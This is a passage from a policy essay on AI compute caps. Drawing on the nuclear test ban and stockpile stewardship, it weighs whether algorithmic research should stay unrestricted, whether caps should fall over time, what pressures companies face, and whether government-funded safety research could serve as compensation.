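Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown by American companies would hold China back even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. But under a cap that didn't restrict algorithms, American research on them would continue, and so would the leaks. Better security could reduce the leaks, but anyone could still use the methods that Americans published.

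### What a company needs from its work

A warhead is adequate as long as it would still explode as intended. The weapons laboratories also had a single customer, the American government, which kept paying them after testing stopped. A commercial AI developer has to satisfy investors and compete for customers with companies whose models keep improving.

Anthropic's recent decisions suggest how much this matters. Its shares began trading in November 2026 and fell below their initial price in the week before Amodei's second essay. A Reuters report in The Straits Times linked the company's choice of a 14-day wait, when Amodei was recommending 60 to 90 days, to investor pressure. This was the reporter's interpretation, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also observed that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees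 that its competitors would do the same. He calculated that if six more generations of models led to a catastrophe, the 14-day waits would postpone it by only 84 days.

A cap that applied to everyone would help with this problem, because no company would fall behind by obeying it. But customers would still want better models, which is a reason to leave algorithms unrestricted. That reason is stronger for a company than it was for a weapons laboratory, which could survive on public money without making better weapons.

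Companies might also gain from a cap. Training uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of their plan, the share of a company's compute spent on making AI more capable falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and the share spent serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argued that developers may sincerely want a slowdown but would also benefit from it strategically. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. These remarks resemble the suspicion that Washington wanted the test ban because it was ahead. But a compute cap would protect a company's lead only if that lead came from better methods rather than more chips.

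### The case for leaving algorithms free

Supporters of such a cap could point out that developers have already backed slowing down, provided that progress does not stop. In 1995 the American military and the weapons laboratories accepted a zero-yield test ban on similar terms, because they expected to still be able to do their jobs. A cap that let companies keep improving their products would meet Amodei's condition that pacing should not halt technical progress, but a ban on algorithmic research would not.

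Even a temporary cap could still gain a useful amount of time. In the middle case worked out earlier for a three-year cap, capability rose at about two-fifths of its former pace, so a year's progress would take about two and a half years. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study how to make models behave as intended.

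A weak cap could also serve as a first step. The test ban began with a moratorium, and governments agreed on zero yield only after years of argument about small explosions. If countries learned to count chips and inspect data centres under a weak cap, a stronger one would be easier to adopt later. Scher and colleagues proposed building up to their full agreement in stages for much the same reason.

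This argument depends on AI developers valuing permitted algorithmic research as a replacement for compute, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Developers already have both, so a cap would only take compute away from them. By contrast, Congress and Clinton had already stopped the weapons laboratories' tests by 1993. A permitted alternative may help developers accept a cap once a government seems likely to impose one, but it is less likely to make them ask for one.

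### The case against

Critics could reply that a compute cap is meant to delay dangerous capabilities, and that leaving algorithms unrestricted would let companies reach them sooner. Companies that could no longer use more compute would have a strong incentive to put more people and AI systems to work on algorithmic efficiency. If AI greatly speeds up that research, a cap based on past rates of progress could become ineffective within a few years.

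When the cap ended, developers would also have much better methods and all the chips they had gathered in the meantime. Suppose a company trained at 10²⁴ FLOP for three years while efficiency rose 23-fold. If it could then train at 10²⁶ FLOP, its next model would combine that efficiency gain with 100 times more compute. Its last capped model would already have the efficiency gain, so effective compute would suddenly rise 100-fold from one model to the next. The years under the cap would have been wasted unless researchers had used them to make that jump safer. Limiting hardware as well as training runs would make the jump smaller.

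Countries without leading AI companies could make a version of India's complaint, saying that the leaders had accepted a compute cap only after acquiring skilled researchers, secret methods and models trained with far more compute than the cap would allow. Unless the agreement required the leaders to delete those models, they would keep that advantage and could distil the models into smaller ones.

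The complaint would be only partly fair. A lagging state could copy published algorithms, whereas India could not copy the results of American nuclear tests. An equal cap would also hold back the countries with the most chips more than those with few. However, a cap would give companies more reason to keep their methods secret, so the most important algorithms might spread less easily.

Banning algorithmic research would not settle this complaint. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. States outside the agreement could not own AI chips that might be used to build superintelligence. In return for joining, states would get access to AI for permitted uses. The NPT similarly offers civil nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to build weapons, and India has always refused to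 join.

### A cap that falls

Negotiators could leave algorithms unrestricted and lower the cap to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. For example, if they expected efficiency to triple each year, they could cut the cap each year to a third of its previous level.

Published estimates of efficiency vary so much that the forecast could easily be wrong. The table shows how much compute would have been needed at the start to match the result of a run at the cap three years later.

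| Actual yearly gain in efficiency | Cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap that falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If efficiency rose more slowly than expected, developers could train only weaker models than before. If it rose tenfold a year, the falling cap would still allow a 37-fold gain, but that would be much closer to what negotiators wanted than the 1,000-fold gain a fixed cap would allow.

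An expert body could revise the limit each year as new evidence appeared, and Scher and colleagues would allow such changes after their agreement took effect. The experts would need to know how good the best methods were, and developers would know this first. A company that reported an improvement would help lower its own limit, so it would have a reason to hide the improvement. The directors of the weapons laboratories had no such reason to hide problems in their yearly reports on the warheads, because bad news could bring the laboratories more money.

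A falling cap would also be harder for developers to accept. If it fell as fast as efficiency rose, their research could make the same model cheaper but never produce a better one, so they would lose most of what made permitted research attractive. As a compromise, negotiators could lower the cap more slowly and bargain over how much progress to permit. If efficiency tripled each year while the cap halved, capability would grow as though compute were rising by 50% a year, or about 3.4-fold over three years.

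Any falling cap becomes harder to enforce over time. If MIRI's limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would take a little over four years to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's agreement requires no monitoring.

### Safety research as the counterpart to stewardship

Governments could also win consent by paying developers for different work, as the American government did with the weapons laboratories. A compute cap could come with a large programme of safety research that is exempt from the limit or paid for by governments.

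*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among safety research, customers and making AI more capable. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed was 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduced it to 51 per cent. If the chance was 25 per cent, the same move reduced it to 14 per cent. The starting figures are assumptions, and so is how much each unit of compute improves safety, so the results show only that such a programme could matter. Gan also found that committing to such a programme before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

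That exception is a serious difficulty because a company could do much of its ordinary research under the heading of safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes AI more capable against the limit, even if it also improves safety, but they admit there would be many borderline cases. Stewardship had a clearer boundary because subcritical experiments and simulations did not produce nuclear explosions, however much designers learned from them.

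Safety research would also replace less of what developers had given up than stewardship did, because it does not supply the extra capability that a larger training run would have provided. It would work mainly as compensation. The American government could compensate three laboratories that it already funded. To compensate AI companies, it would have to match what their investors expect to earn from more capable models, which could cost far more than stewardship.

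The research might be more valuable as a way to decide when to raise the cap. Under a rule like Clinton's yearly certification of the stockpile, developers could train larger models only after independent experts agreed that the developers could control the existing ones. Westover doubts that this would work yet, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe. The weapons laboratories could at least check their predictions against the results of past explosions.
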